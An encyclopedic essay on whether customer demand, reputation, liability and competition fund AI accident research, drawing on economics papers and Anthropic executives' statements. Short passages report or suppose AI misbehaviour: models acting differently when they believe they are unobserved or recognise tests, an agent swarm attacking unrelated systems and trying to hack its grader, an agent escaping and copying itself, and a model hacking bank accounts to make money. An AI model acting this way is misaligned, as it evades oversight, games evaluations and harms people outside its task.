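# Market demand for reliable AI products as a driver of accident research

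## The claim that buyers pay for safer AI

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) earn much of their money by renting out large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks. These models make mistakes, some of them harmful, and finding out why takes expensive research. Many AI executives, and some economists and computer scientists, believe that customers already pay for this research, though governments, charities or the companies' founders could also fund it.

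The strongest version of the argument is that a bank, hospital or software firm will pay extra for a model that fails less often, because it loses money when a model invents a fact, ignores an instruction or breaks on an unforeseen input. Developers compete for that extra money, and since nobody knows how to build a model that never fails, they can win it only by learning why models misbehave. On this view, the methods that hold a model to a bank's instructions today will also keep a far more capable model from doing something catastrophic later. Few defenders of the idea go quite that far, but the full version is the one worth testing, because a mistake about who pays would matter most in the catastrophic cases.

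### What counts as an accident

An AI accident is harm that results when an AI system behaves in a way that neither its developer nor its user intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) distinguish accidents from misuse, where someone uses AI unethically and often maliciously, such as by faking a video of a politician. They add a third category, structural risk, where harm comes from the incentives and surroundings that a technology creates or enters. For example, if AI helped one country track another's missile submarines, the second country might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if no system malfunctioned and nobody misused one.

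Accidents and structural risks overlap, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example shows why that matters for any argument about markets. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit because of its poor market prospects. A car that brakes for no visible reason looks unreliable, so switching off the brake protected the car's appearance of quality while making it more dangerous.

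Some people dislike the word "accident" because it seems to excuse the company. In a LessWrong discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. That usage is sensible, and it counts negligent harm as an accident if nobody intended the harm.

Reliability means how consistently a system does what someone asked, across repeated tries and varied conditions. Robustness is acceptable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) worried that modern machine learning lacks robustness, describing it as powerful but fragile, liable to fail unpredictably and cripple the larger system that contains it. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. An agent is an AI system that takes actions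 with tools over many steps instead of only producing text, so its errors can do damage before anyone sees them.

Accident research is the technical work of finding, understanding and preventing unintended behaviour. It includes alignment (getting a model to act as its developers and users intend), interpretability (working out from a model's internal computations why it produces a given output), robustness, and evaluation (testing). When a trucking firm buys driving software, the software's maker is the provider, the firm is the deployer, and a cyclist whom the truck hits is a third party. Economists call the cyclist's injury a negative externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction.

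### Who makes the claim

The best-known advocates of this claim work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded it, in part because they thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety. In spring 2026 its president, Daniela Amodei, told an audience at Stanford's business school that safety and revenue conflict less than people expect. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she said (transcript in McDowell 2026). She added that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which are averse to risk, and that none of them wishes Claude would hallucinate more.

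Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn, "Businesses value trust and reliability." Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that the founders had no idea at the start how they would make money, and then found what Amodei calls "synergies" between safety work and the models that large companies wanted. Kate Jensen, until recently Anthropic's head of sales, summed up what customers want to know as "Does the model do what you asked it to do? Yes or no?" She said that having a model that does what it is asked should not set one supplier apart from another, but in AI it currently does.

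Dario Amodei qualified the claim, telling Kahn that companies selling to consumers tend to end up making money from attention and advertising, which rewards them for making products addictive. By this reasoning, demand favors safety when the buyer is a firm that stands to lose from failures, but may work against it when the user is someone looking for entertainment.

All three speakers sell the product. Anthropic's rapid growth and its filing to go public give them strong reason to describe safety as a commercial strength. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (2026), Kahn called Amodei's essay as much a marketing message as a prophecy, though he did not think Amodei insincere. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic of exaggerating threats to win rules that it was best placed to satisfy.

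People with no AI model to sell have made a similar argument, which is better evidence that it has merit. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AI Risk, Again* (2023) that large organisations are already, in effect, superintelligent compared with any individual, and that competition between them keeps their leaders' self-dealing tolerable. He expects the same of AI ventures, because owners have good reason to control their systems, ordinary testing will turn up alignment problems, and the transition to an AI-dominated economy would last about a decade, long enough for testers to notice. This account hardly mentions customers, but Hanson's Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) argues that law and competition push suppliers toward AI that behaves lawfully and gives customers more of what they want, and that when alignment goes wrong, the suppliers and their customers "mostly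 pay the price".

Hanson thinks, however, that people should mostly save their resources until concrete problems appear in actual systems, and he does not claim that the market funds much research in advance. Nobody in 1500, he writes, could have worked out how to control twentieth-century weapons. He concedes that firms sometimes cheat customers in ways customers cannot see, and sometimes harm everyone a little, as polluters do, but he considers such cases rare. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the organisation responsible, he would extend liability law and perhaps make companies carry insurance.

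In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position by different reasoning. They write that "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," and predict that market forces will be the main reason companies put more and more human work into controlling AI. They expect these forces to give developers and deployers enough incentive to prevent accidents in many cases, with safety regulation filling the gaps. They also describe three ways they could be wrong. The gains from deploying AI first might be so large that careful firms lose to reckless ones. A careless deployer might be so big that its eventual bankruptcy would not make up for the harm, for example if one agent controlled almost every consumer device and wiped the data. Or a small, obscure deployer might lose control of an agent that escapes and copies itself.

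People outside the industry who argue that buyers will pay for safer AI also rely on law. Hanson relies on liability, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation. None of them expects customer demand alone to make AI safe.

### Four steps that can each fail

The full argument is a chain, and evidence can bear on each part of it separately:

1. Buyers can see how reliable a model is.
2. They pay for the difference, by choosing the more reliable model or accepting a higher price.
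3. Sellers respond with research into why models fail, and not only with patches and marketing.
4. That research also prevents the most serious accidents.

Customers can judge reliability most easily when they repeat the same task thousands of times and can count the errors. It is much harder for them to notice a fault that shows up once in ten million uses. Kahn reports a Salesforce manager's account that customers in finance and health care pushed the company toward Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure, and adds that independent benchmarks support them. Those customers seem to have been right, but a good sales team can also make customers feel that a product is secure. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the races to the bottom in steamboats, mining and meatpacking partly to consumers' difficulty in judging how safe a product is.

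It is hard to tell from sales alone whether buyers pay for reliability. According to Kahn, Claude has won business customers largely because it did better than rivals at the tasks they cared about, above all coding. The design company Figma picked it for a new product because its code was consistently impressive. More capable models are usually more dependable too, so a contract like Figma's does not show which quality the customer paid for. Sales also depend on price. Kahn found that most large companies would pay more for even a slight edge in accuracy on essential tasks, but he expected that this could change as rival models converge, and competitors already charged considerably less.

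Even if buyers notice and pay for safer AI, their money may not lead to accident research. A developer whose model misstates a client's refund policy can block that one answer or find out why the model guesses when it does not know. Either will satisfy the client who complained, but blocking the answer is cheaper. Customers who pay for "safety" may also be buying different kinds of work. Several of the measures Kahn describes at Anthropic aim mainly at misuse: filters that screen prompts for attempts to get around the model's rules, a team that investigates suspicious users, and the removal of papers on dangerous viruses from the training data. Constitutional AI, which trains a model on a written set of principles, is closer to accident research because it changes how the model behaves in general.

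The market argument depends most on its last step, that work prompted by customers' complaints ends up preventing disasters. Kahn argues for the reverse link, that many of the steps Anthropic took against catastrophic risk also made its models more reliable and controllable. Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) gives reasons to doubt that fixing what customers complain about would reliably prevent disasters. He reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's pre-release tests as tests, and that a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal state to make it believe it was unobserved. He compares interpretability to opening up a watch that still ticks normally but will break next month. A buyer who sees a model working normally has no reason to pay for that kind of inspection.

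Hanson and Amodei also disagree about scale, and much of the argument depends on it. Hanson can accept that some AI ventures will suffer something like a coup, since each would be a small part of the world economy and the rest would carry on. Amodei replies to this kind of reasoning that AI systems share training techniques, and perhaps a handful of underlying models, so they may all fail in the same way at once. Customers can leave a bad supplier, and other companies can learn from its failure, when failures are independent, but correlated failures may leave customers without a better supplier to switch to.

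### A race to the top and a race to the bottom

Dario Amodei, the executive most associated with the idea that buyers pay for safer AI, has also written that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", can make the risks of lost control, misuse and economic disruption more acute (Amodei, 2026). His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called for companies to improve their models more slowly.

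Amodei gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and he feared the process could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. He also pointed to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without being asked to, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned, more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars. He proposed three measures: outside evaluators working inside each company, which Anthropic immediately committed to; common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic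 countries; and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

In the same essay he restated an idea he had earlier put to TIME, in *Inside Anthropic*, of a "race to the top" in which Anthropic would show that a careful company can succeed commercially, and so lead companies to compete on safety. In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he thinks this works. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that he asks those who join because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he reports, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He calls such pressures "market-like forces" and compares them to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He mentions customers only in passing, saying that something similar "sometimes"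 happens among them. His best evidence for the race to the top therefore comes from the market for researchers, and reveals little about the buyers on whom Jensen's version depends.

The two views are consistent because buyers reward some kinds of care and punish others. Among models already on sale, the more dependable one has an advantage. But customers do not reward a developer for spending months studying a model before release, and the developer loses business in the meantime. Daniela Amodei made this distinction at Stanford, saying that safety and business had been entirely in alignment until recently, but that now "the tension is about time". Anthropic had held back a powerful new model because of what it could do in a cyberattack, and customers who agreed about the danger still wanted access.

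Her brother has described the same cost for years. He told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic delayed its first Claude by roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and that the delay had real commercial consequences. Fortune (2026) quoted him in February as saying the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder. If customers covered the full cost of that work, it would not add to the pressure. These admissions are more credible than the sales pitch because they undercut it, though they also suit a company that wants to be known for sacrifice.

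Demand can therefore lift spending on accident research well above zero and still leave it too low to protect people who buy nothing. Each company may prefer a world in which all of them are careful, yet be unable to afford being careful alone. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield have analysed this as a collective action problem. Amodei concluded in January that steering research has "some commercial benefits", but that the race would still make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI acting on its own, and that legislation was the only solution. By November he had outlined such a law, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. A cautious bank might well pay for the audits, but it has no reason to pay its supplier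 to release the next model later.

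## When a seller's reputation is enough to keep a product safe

Competition can put careful developers at a disadvantage, but even a seller with no rivals may neglect safety, because customers reward only the qualities that they can see and care about. Economists have studied this problem since at least 1970. Their examples are mostly products such as used cars, washing machines and hamburgers, but much of what they found applies to AI models.

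Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that a market can disappear when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. In his example, the quality of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car would be worth selling if buyers could see its quality. Since they cannot, all cars must have the same price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75. Lowering the price doesn't help, because owners of the better cars then stop selling. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars sell.

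The market for AI is not disappearing, but a weaker version of Akerlof's lemons problem fits it well. He pointed out that when buyers judge goods by the average, most of the reward for good quality goes to the sellers as a group. A developer that halves its rate of dangerous failures in a way no customer can check makes AI models slightly safer on average, but earns no more than before.

Akerlof also listed arrangements that keep real markets going. Guarantees shift the risk to the seller, and licences certify the skill of doctors and barbers. Brand names give the customer "a means of retaliation", since a disappointed customer stops buying. AI executives who say that customers pay for trust are relying on this last arrangement.

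Customers can retaliate only if they notice that something went wrong. A shopper can inspect a coat before buying it and judge a wine after drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence" for qualities that buyers struggle to judge even after use. A driver whose car runs again does not know whether the mechanic needed to replace the part. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites a US government survey that classed more than half of car repairs as unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. The Swiss result is what one would expect if sellers take advantage of customers who cannot judge what they need, though doctors may simply like surgery less.

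Some qualities of an AI model are easy to judge, while others are hidden. A lawyer who looks up a citation that a model invented learns at once that it is false, but a software firm may not learn that a model's code contains a security hole until someone exploits it. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt notes that engineers who cannot judge the security of generated code will not pay more for safer code. He adds that AI developers may not know how to make the code safe, and that engineers who realise this may stop asking for safer code.

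### What a seller must stand to lose

A reputation restrains a seller only if losing it would cost the seller money. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market without courts, in which managers care only about wealth and customers instantly tell one another about any seller who cheats. Even then, they found, buyers have no protection if competition has pushed the price down to cost. An honest seller earns nothing beyond its costs, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, and it could make one very profitable sale by cheating. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality they can verify. Sellers will supply quality that buyers can't verify only if the price stays far enough above cost to give an honest firm future profits worth protecting. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who noticed that goldsmiths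 earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metal.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large those profits have to be. A simplified version of his argument uses four quantities. The seller earns a premium of p a year, which is the extra profit it makes because buyers trust it. It could save g a year by skipping safety work. Each year that it skips the work, buyers find out with probability d, and if they do, they stop paying the premium for good. The seller discounts future money at a yearly rate r. At a rate of 10%, for example, a dollar next year is worth about 91 cents today.

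At that rate of discount, a premium that arrives every year from next year on is worth p/r today. Skipping the work for one year therefore brings in g and costs the seller, on average, d × p/r. The seller stays honest only if the expected cost is at least as large as the saving:

d × p/r ≥ g, or equivalently p ≥ r × g/d

A seller that plans to skip the work every year until buyers notice faces the same condition. Suppose that the work costs $10 million a year and the discount rate is 10%. The smallest premium that keeps the seller honest then depends on how likely buyers are to find out:

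| Yearly chance that buyers find out | Smallest yearly premium that keeps the seller honest |
|---|---|
| 90% | $1.1 million |
| 10% | $10 million |
| 1% | $100 million |
| 0.1% | $1 billion |

This condition does not depend on how much harm the fault does. A deadly fault and a trivial one require the same premium if buyers are equally likely to notice them and equally ready to leave.

The working paper behind the article, which Shapiro (1980) wrote at the US Federal Trade Commission, makes the same division by the chance of detection and gives safety features as an example of something buyers find hard to judge even after purchase. It also shows that slower detection raises the premium a seller needs. If buyers always find out after one year, the seller in the example needs $1 million a year. If they find out after ten years, it needs about $16 million, because it collects both the premium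 and the savings for those ten years. The premium also rises if customers forgive the seller. If they came back two years after catching it, the $1.1 million in the table would become $6.4 million.

A legal minimum standard lowers the premiums in the table, because it leaves less to save by cheating. If regulators could check and enforce $8 million of the $10 million of safety work, every premium would fall by four fifths. Shapiro notes that a standard also bans cheap products that some buyers would prefer. Even so, the lower premiums are a reason to want safety rules in markets where reputation already works fairly well, since they make it easier for reputation to ensure that sellers do the rest of the safety work.

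The condition may be too pessimistic about some AI companies. Some founders would do the work even if it lost them money, and employees who might talk to the press raise the chance that buyers find out. A very large developer could also earn a premium of $1 billion, which would meet the condition even in the last row of the table. But safety can cost far more than $10 million. If being careful meant releasing models later and losing $1 billion a year in sales, a 0.1% chance of discovery would require a premium of $100 billion a year.

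### Why rare faults go unseen

Buyers mostly find out about a fault by running into it. If a fault occurs once in 50 uses, a customer who uses the product 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing it. If it occurs once in 100,000 uses, a customer who uses the product 10,000 times a year has only about a 10% chance of seeing it that year. That customer would need about 300,000 uses for a 95% chance of seeing it, and many more to tell whether another company's model fails half as often. The seller in the example would need a premium of about $10.5 million to stay honest if those 10,000 uses a year were the only check on it.

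Customers who share their experiences can detect faults that each of them would rarely see alone. If a model handles a billion requests a day, a 1-in-100,000 fault occurs 10,000 times a day, and customers who share what they see should discover it quickly. Klein and Leffler assumed that customers do this, and observed in a footnote that the price premium needed to assure quality rises when customers communicate badly or forget.

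The developer usually knows more than anyone else about how safe its product is. Developers know which safety problems arose during development and how a model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries. Customers cannot look up a failure rate either. Systems in older safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but according to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give such assurances for AI.

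Wide use helps buyers discover a fault only after the fault has caused failures that they can recognise when they happen.

### Four illustrations

Better information would solve some of these problems. The four cases below use invented numbers to illustrate what buyers would pay for if they knew every risk exactly.

When errors are frequent and cost the buyer money, the market gives a developer reason to fix them. For example, if a company uses a model to answer a million questions a year, and each of the 2% it gets wrong costs the company $5, the company loses $100,000 a year. If the developer can eliminate the errors for $60,000 a year, both sides gain from any extra charge between $60,000 and $100,000. The developer could also guarantee its answers by refunding $5 for each wrong one, though Shapiro warns that guarantees are usually incomplete, as when a washing machine that should last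 ten years comes with a one-year guarantee.

Suppose the company instead screens tenants for landlords. The model's mistakes still cost $100,000 a year, but 90% of this falls on applicants whom the model wrongly reports as bad payers. The landlords lose only $10,000, so the company and its clients will offer the developer at most $10,000 for better answers. Nobody buys the $60,000 fix, even though it would save $100,000. More information would not change this, because the landlords are already fully informed and the applicants are not customers.

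Kolt gives the example of tools such as GitHub Copilot, which programmers use to write code. When that code contains a security hole, most of the harm falls on the people who use the finished software, who never chose the tool. Kolt compares this harm to carbon emissions and gives several reasons why the victims can do little about it. They may struggle to trace the harm to the tool, especially since the programmers who failed to check the code may be liable themselves. Each victim may lose too little to bother suing even when the total is large, and the total may be more than any company or insurer could pay. The toolmaker can still lose business, since people can abandon software that exposes their data, and the firm that wrote it will then want a better tool. This doesn't happen when the victim has no dealings with anyone in the chain, like a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car.

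Bengio and colleagues make the same point about AI in general. They write that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of the possible harms fall on third parties. They conclude that companies may therefore have too little reason to do safety research.

The gap is wider still for rare catastrophes. Suppose that an AI system has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a loss of $10 trillion, and that the company responsible is worth $500 billion. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year, so removing the risk would be worth up to that much. The company's owners can lose no more than the company, so their expected loss is at most $50 million a year. They therefore have reason to spend at most a twentieth of what the risk justifies.

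A loss of this size is conceivable. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, compared with $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina. A $500 billion company could in principle cover Katrina's cost four times over, but only about 3% of the pandemic's. In practice it could pay less, since most of its value comes from future profits that the disaster would probably destroy.

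Finally, suppose that a fault will appear only in the next model, because today's is not capable enough to behave that way. Today's buyers lose nothing from the fault, so they will not pay for research into it. The developer might still do the research if it expected buyers of the next model to notice the improvement and pay for it, just as drug companies spend years developing products for future customers. But the research may take longer than the next model does. If the research takes three years and the model arrives in one, a developer that starts today will be two years late, and one that waits for customers to complain will be three years late.

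The results may also be hard to sell. Friedman points out that one company's use of a tool for keeping models aligned does not stop others from using it, and that rivals may easily copy it once it is released. The company that pays for the research then gets only part of the benefit, even if every developer ends up safer.

### How far liability closes the gap

Courts could make developers pay for harm that their customers ignore, but some legal scholars think courts already make companies pay too readily for harm to their own customers. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that for widely sold products, such as cars and drugs, market forces and regulation already do most of what lawsuits by customers could do. Problems with these products attract attention, sales fall, and regulators step in. They found no measurable safety gain from product liability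 for any of the several widely sold products that researchers had studied. They also found that the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that this evidence is scant, consisting of anecdotes about falling sales, some economic theory, and a brief review of inconclusive studies. Those studies compare how well strict liability deters with how well negligence does, under which a company pays only if it was careless. They do not examine what would happen if injured customers could not sue at all, which is the change Polinsky and Shavell's argument supports. Goldberg and Zipursky also think the argument leaves out the main point of the law, which is that someone a company has wrongfully injured should be able to hold it to account. Polinsky and Shavell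 leave fairness out deliberately, as economists usually do.

Goldberg and Zipursky are right that failing to measure an effect is weak evidence that there is none. For AI accidents, though, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about liability apply where market forces and regulation are strong, and they say liability is more useful for products that few people buy. They also see a stronger case for liability when the victims are strangers, such as fishermen ruined by an oil spill or people living near a chemical plant that explodes. These victims are not customers, so the company does not lose sales by harming them. The tenants in the illustration are strangers in this sense. If they could recover their $90,000, the developer would have a strong reason to buy the $60,000 fix, and if the fix worked, nobody would need to pay lawyers.

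Some experimental evidence suggests that liability can work where reputation does not. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people play buyers and sellers. Each buyer had either a minor or a major problem, and only the seller knew which. A seller could supply a cheap remedy that was useless for a major problem. The researchers varied whether sellers had to supply an adequate remedy, whether buyers could check which remedy they had received, whether buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and whether they could choose among several sellers. Requiring an adequate remedy made the market work much better, while letting buyers recognise sellers made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers who were free to supply inadequate remedies often did so.

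Reputation might work better outside the laboratory, since buyers in this experiment could not learn how a seller had treated anyone else. Earlier experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran found that reputation helped when buyers could judge quality after the purchase. Liability would probably work less well outside the laboratory, because in the experiment it was automatic and free. Sellers could not supply a bad remedy, and buyers did not have to hire a lawyer or prove anything.

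*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American tort law already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, whether or not those people are customers. In one of its examples, a user tells a model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts to do it. The developer might well be liable if it had failed to guard against such behaviour. But the victims would have to show that the developer's choices caused their loss, even though they might never learn that an AI system was involved. A final judgment can also take years or even decades. At a 10% discount rate, a company that expects to pay $100 million in ten years will spend no more than about $39 million today to avoid it.

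The law is weakest on faults that have not yet appeared. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a company usually does not have to pay for injuries it could not have foreseen. A New Jersey court once allowed people to sue over a danger that nobody could have known about when the product was sold, but according to Goldberg and Zipursky, it soon limited that ruling. Excusing unforeseeable injuries could discourage accident research, because a developer that finds a hidden fault can no longer call the injury unforeseeable. Public warnings from AI experts reduce this problem by making it harder for any developer to claim ignorance. Some courts may also ask whether a careful company would have looked for the fault.

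Even a perfect court could not collect money that a company does not have. As Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to be careful or to buy insurance. The $500 billion company in the illustration would have to pay at least $1 billion a year to insure against the whole $10 trillion loss, but its owners' expected loss without insurance is only $50 million a year, so it will not buy that policy unless the law forces it to. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that insurers cannot price AI risks until governments have settled who would be liable for what.

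Friedman tries to get around the limit by proposing that if one leading AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the others would have to cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by things like its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman borrows the idea from American insurers, who have to contribute when one of them goes bankrupt.

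If five companies, each worth $500 billion, joined such a scheme, together they could lose $2.5 trillion, only a quarter of a $10 trillion loss. The company that created the risk would have no more reason to be careful than before, since it could still lose only its own $500 billion. But the other four would now face a combined expected loss of $200 million a year because of its carelessness. Friedman hopes that they would respond by agreeing on safety practices, sharing alignment tools and paying for outside audits, and suggests exempting them from competition law so that they could.

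A company may take more risks if others will pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer to this objection is that the others would pay only once the company had spent everything it had. He also notes that the public now bears the costs that a bankrupt company cannot pay. Competitors would at least know enough to object to recklessness and have a reason to do so.

Two other problems look harder to solve. A disaster that one AI company caused would probably cut the value of all of them, especially if their models shared the same flaw, so the money might be gone just when victims needed it. The scheme also depends on ordinary liability law working first, as Friedman acknowledges. If victims cannot prove which company harmed them, the other companies will never have to pay.

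## What happens to safety when AI companies compete

A company without rivals can take its time, but one with rivals may lose sales or fall behind if it is cautious. In economists' formal models, the effect of competition on safety depends mostly on what the companies compete for. Competition for sales tends to make businesses that pay for their own accidents spend more on safety than would be best for them as a group, while competition to reach a powerful technology first tends to make developers hurry.

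### Why a careful company may not stay careful

Companies in most industries have three outside reasons to make safe products: customers pay less for dangerous ones, courts award damages, and regulators impose rules. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, expected these pressures to be weaker for AI. Besides the familiar problems that buyers cannot judge safety and that harm falls on outsiders, they pointed out that developers may not know how risky their own systems are, and that an overconfident developer will spend too little on safety. Regulators need to understand the technology in detail, and companies can avoid their rules by moving to another country. If progress came in a sudden leap, a company could also gain a lead of several years before customers or courts could react.

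Competition can make AI companies less safe when testing takes money and time that could have gone into speed. A company that cuts its testing gets ahead, and the companies it passes then have a reason to cut theirs. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model, in which safety work slows each company down, the company with the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every company with nothing. The companies still cut safety, but by less if they would rather see a rival win than see a disaster.

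Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers together keep safety from falling below a level most people accept. Customer demand can therefore help limit how far a race lowers safety, even if it can't prevent the race.

They describe the choice as a game between two companies, each of which can either be careful or rush. The payoffs below are invented and show what one company earns.

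| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 10 | 0 |
| **Company rushes** | 8 | 4 |

Each company gets a payoff of 10 if both are careful and 4 if both rush. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the company that rushes gets 8. If p is the probability that the rival will be careful, caution has the higher expected payoff only when 10p is more than 8p + 4(1 − p). This means p must be above two thirds, so a company that thinks its rival is only 60% likely to be careful will rush.

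Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely:

- more trust that the other company will be careful (a higher p)
- a larger gain when both are careful
- a smaller loss from being careful alone
- a smaller gain from rushing while the other is careful
- a worse result when both rush

Customers who care about safety change the payoffs for caution and rushing. Suppose they pay a careful company 1 more and a rushing company 1 less, whatever its rival does. A careful company then gets 11 if its rival is careful and 1 if its rival rushes, while a rushing company gets 7 or 3. Caution is now the better choice if a company is more than one third sure that its rival will be careful, down from two thirds. Demand for safety can therefore help even if it doesn't cover the whole cost of caution, because it lowers the amount of trust a company needs. The same demand would be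 too weak if rushing past a careful rival originally paid 12 instead of 8, since no amount of trust would then make caution the better choice in a single round.

In practice companies deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, because a company that rushes now can expect its rivals to rush later. Askell and colleagues also warn that their scenarios are pessimistic. They assume that being first brings a large advantage, but the evidence from other industries is mixed, since later entrants can learn from the pioneer's mistakes. They also treat companies as caring only about profit, though they do not believe this is true.

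### When the companies that use AI compete

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much profit-seeking companies would spend on making a model safer. In the paper's scenario, one provider rents its model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The model lowers each agency's running costs, but accidents cost the agency money in fines and lost reputation. The provider loses nothing directly from these accidents, so it has a reason to invest in safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

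The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do, measured in examples of training data.
2. It bargains with each deployer separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how many examples of its own to add.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell, and the market sets the prices.

Accidents become rarer as the examples add up. With k examples in total, accidents cost the deployer b/k^β for each unit it sells. Tsoy takes this shape from scaling laws, the regular patterns in how a model's errors shrink as its training data grows. The deployer then weighs the cost of accidents against the cost of data, and chooses the k that makes this sum as small as possible:

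A × b/k^β + λk

It should keep adding examples until the next one saves exactly what it costs, which happens when βbA/k^(1+β) = λ. Solving for k gives

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The symbols mean the following:

- b is what accidents cost the deployer per unit sold at the starting level of training.
- β is how quickly accidents fall as data grows. If β is 1, doubling the data halves them.
- A is how much profit the deployer loses when its cost per unit rises by one dollar.
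- λ is the price of one more example.

When β is 1, the formula becomes the square root of bA/λ. Suppose that A is $10 million, accidents cost 40 cents a unit and an example costs $4. The deployer will want 1,000 examples, which cost $4,000 and leave it with $4,000 in accident costs. If new fines quadruple the cost of accidents to $1.60 a unit, it will want 2,000 examples, which doubles its investment and halves the number of accidents.

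By the same arithmetic, a deployer wants fewer examples when accidents hurt someone else, because b counts only the losses that reach the deployer. In the tenant-screening case, landlords bore a tenth of the harm from wrong reports. A deployer that bears a tenth of the losses will want 316 examples instead of 1,000, and its accidents will be about three times as common.

Tsoy finds that deployers generally invest more than the level that would maximise the combined profit of the provider and all the deployers. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take customers from other agencies, which benefits that agency but not the industry as a whole. The size of this excess depends on how many deployers there are and how similar their products are, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With β at 1 and similarity at 0.8, Tsoy's formulas imply that two deployers invest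 about 1.3 times as much as would maximise the industry's profit, and five deployers invest about 1.9 times as much.

This is good support for the view that competition rewards reliability, but it does not follow that more competition always brings more safety. In the same example, each of the five deployers chooses about 20% less safety than each of two deployers would, because each sells less and so gains less from saving a cent on every unit. Making the products more alike first lowers investment, by squeezing profits, and later raises it, because customers switch more readily to whichever company is cheaper. With two deployers, investment starts to rise at a similarity of two thirds.

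Unless there are many deployers, the provider's safety training mostly replaces work that the deployers would have done themselves. They spend less on data, the provider collects part of the saving through its fee, and the final product is exactly as safe as before. But one round of training at the provider helps every deployer at once, so the return on it grows with their number. With enough deployers, the provider does all the training and total investment rises again.

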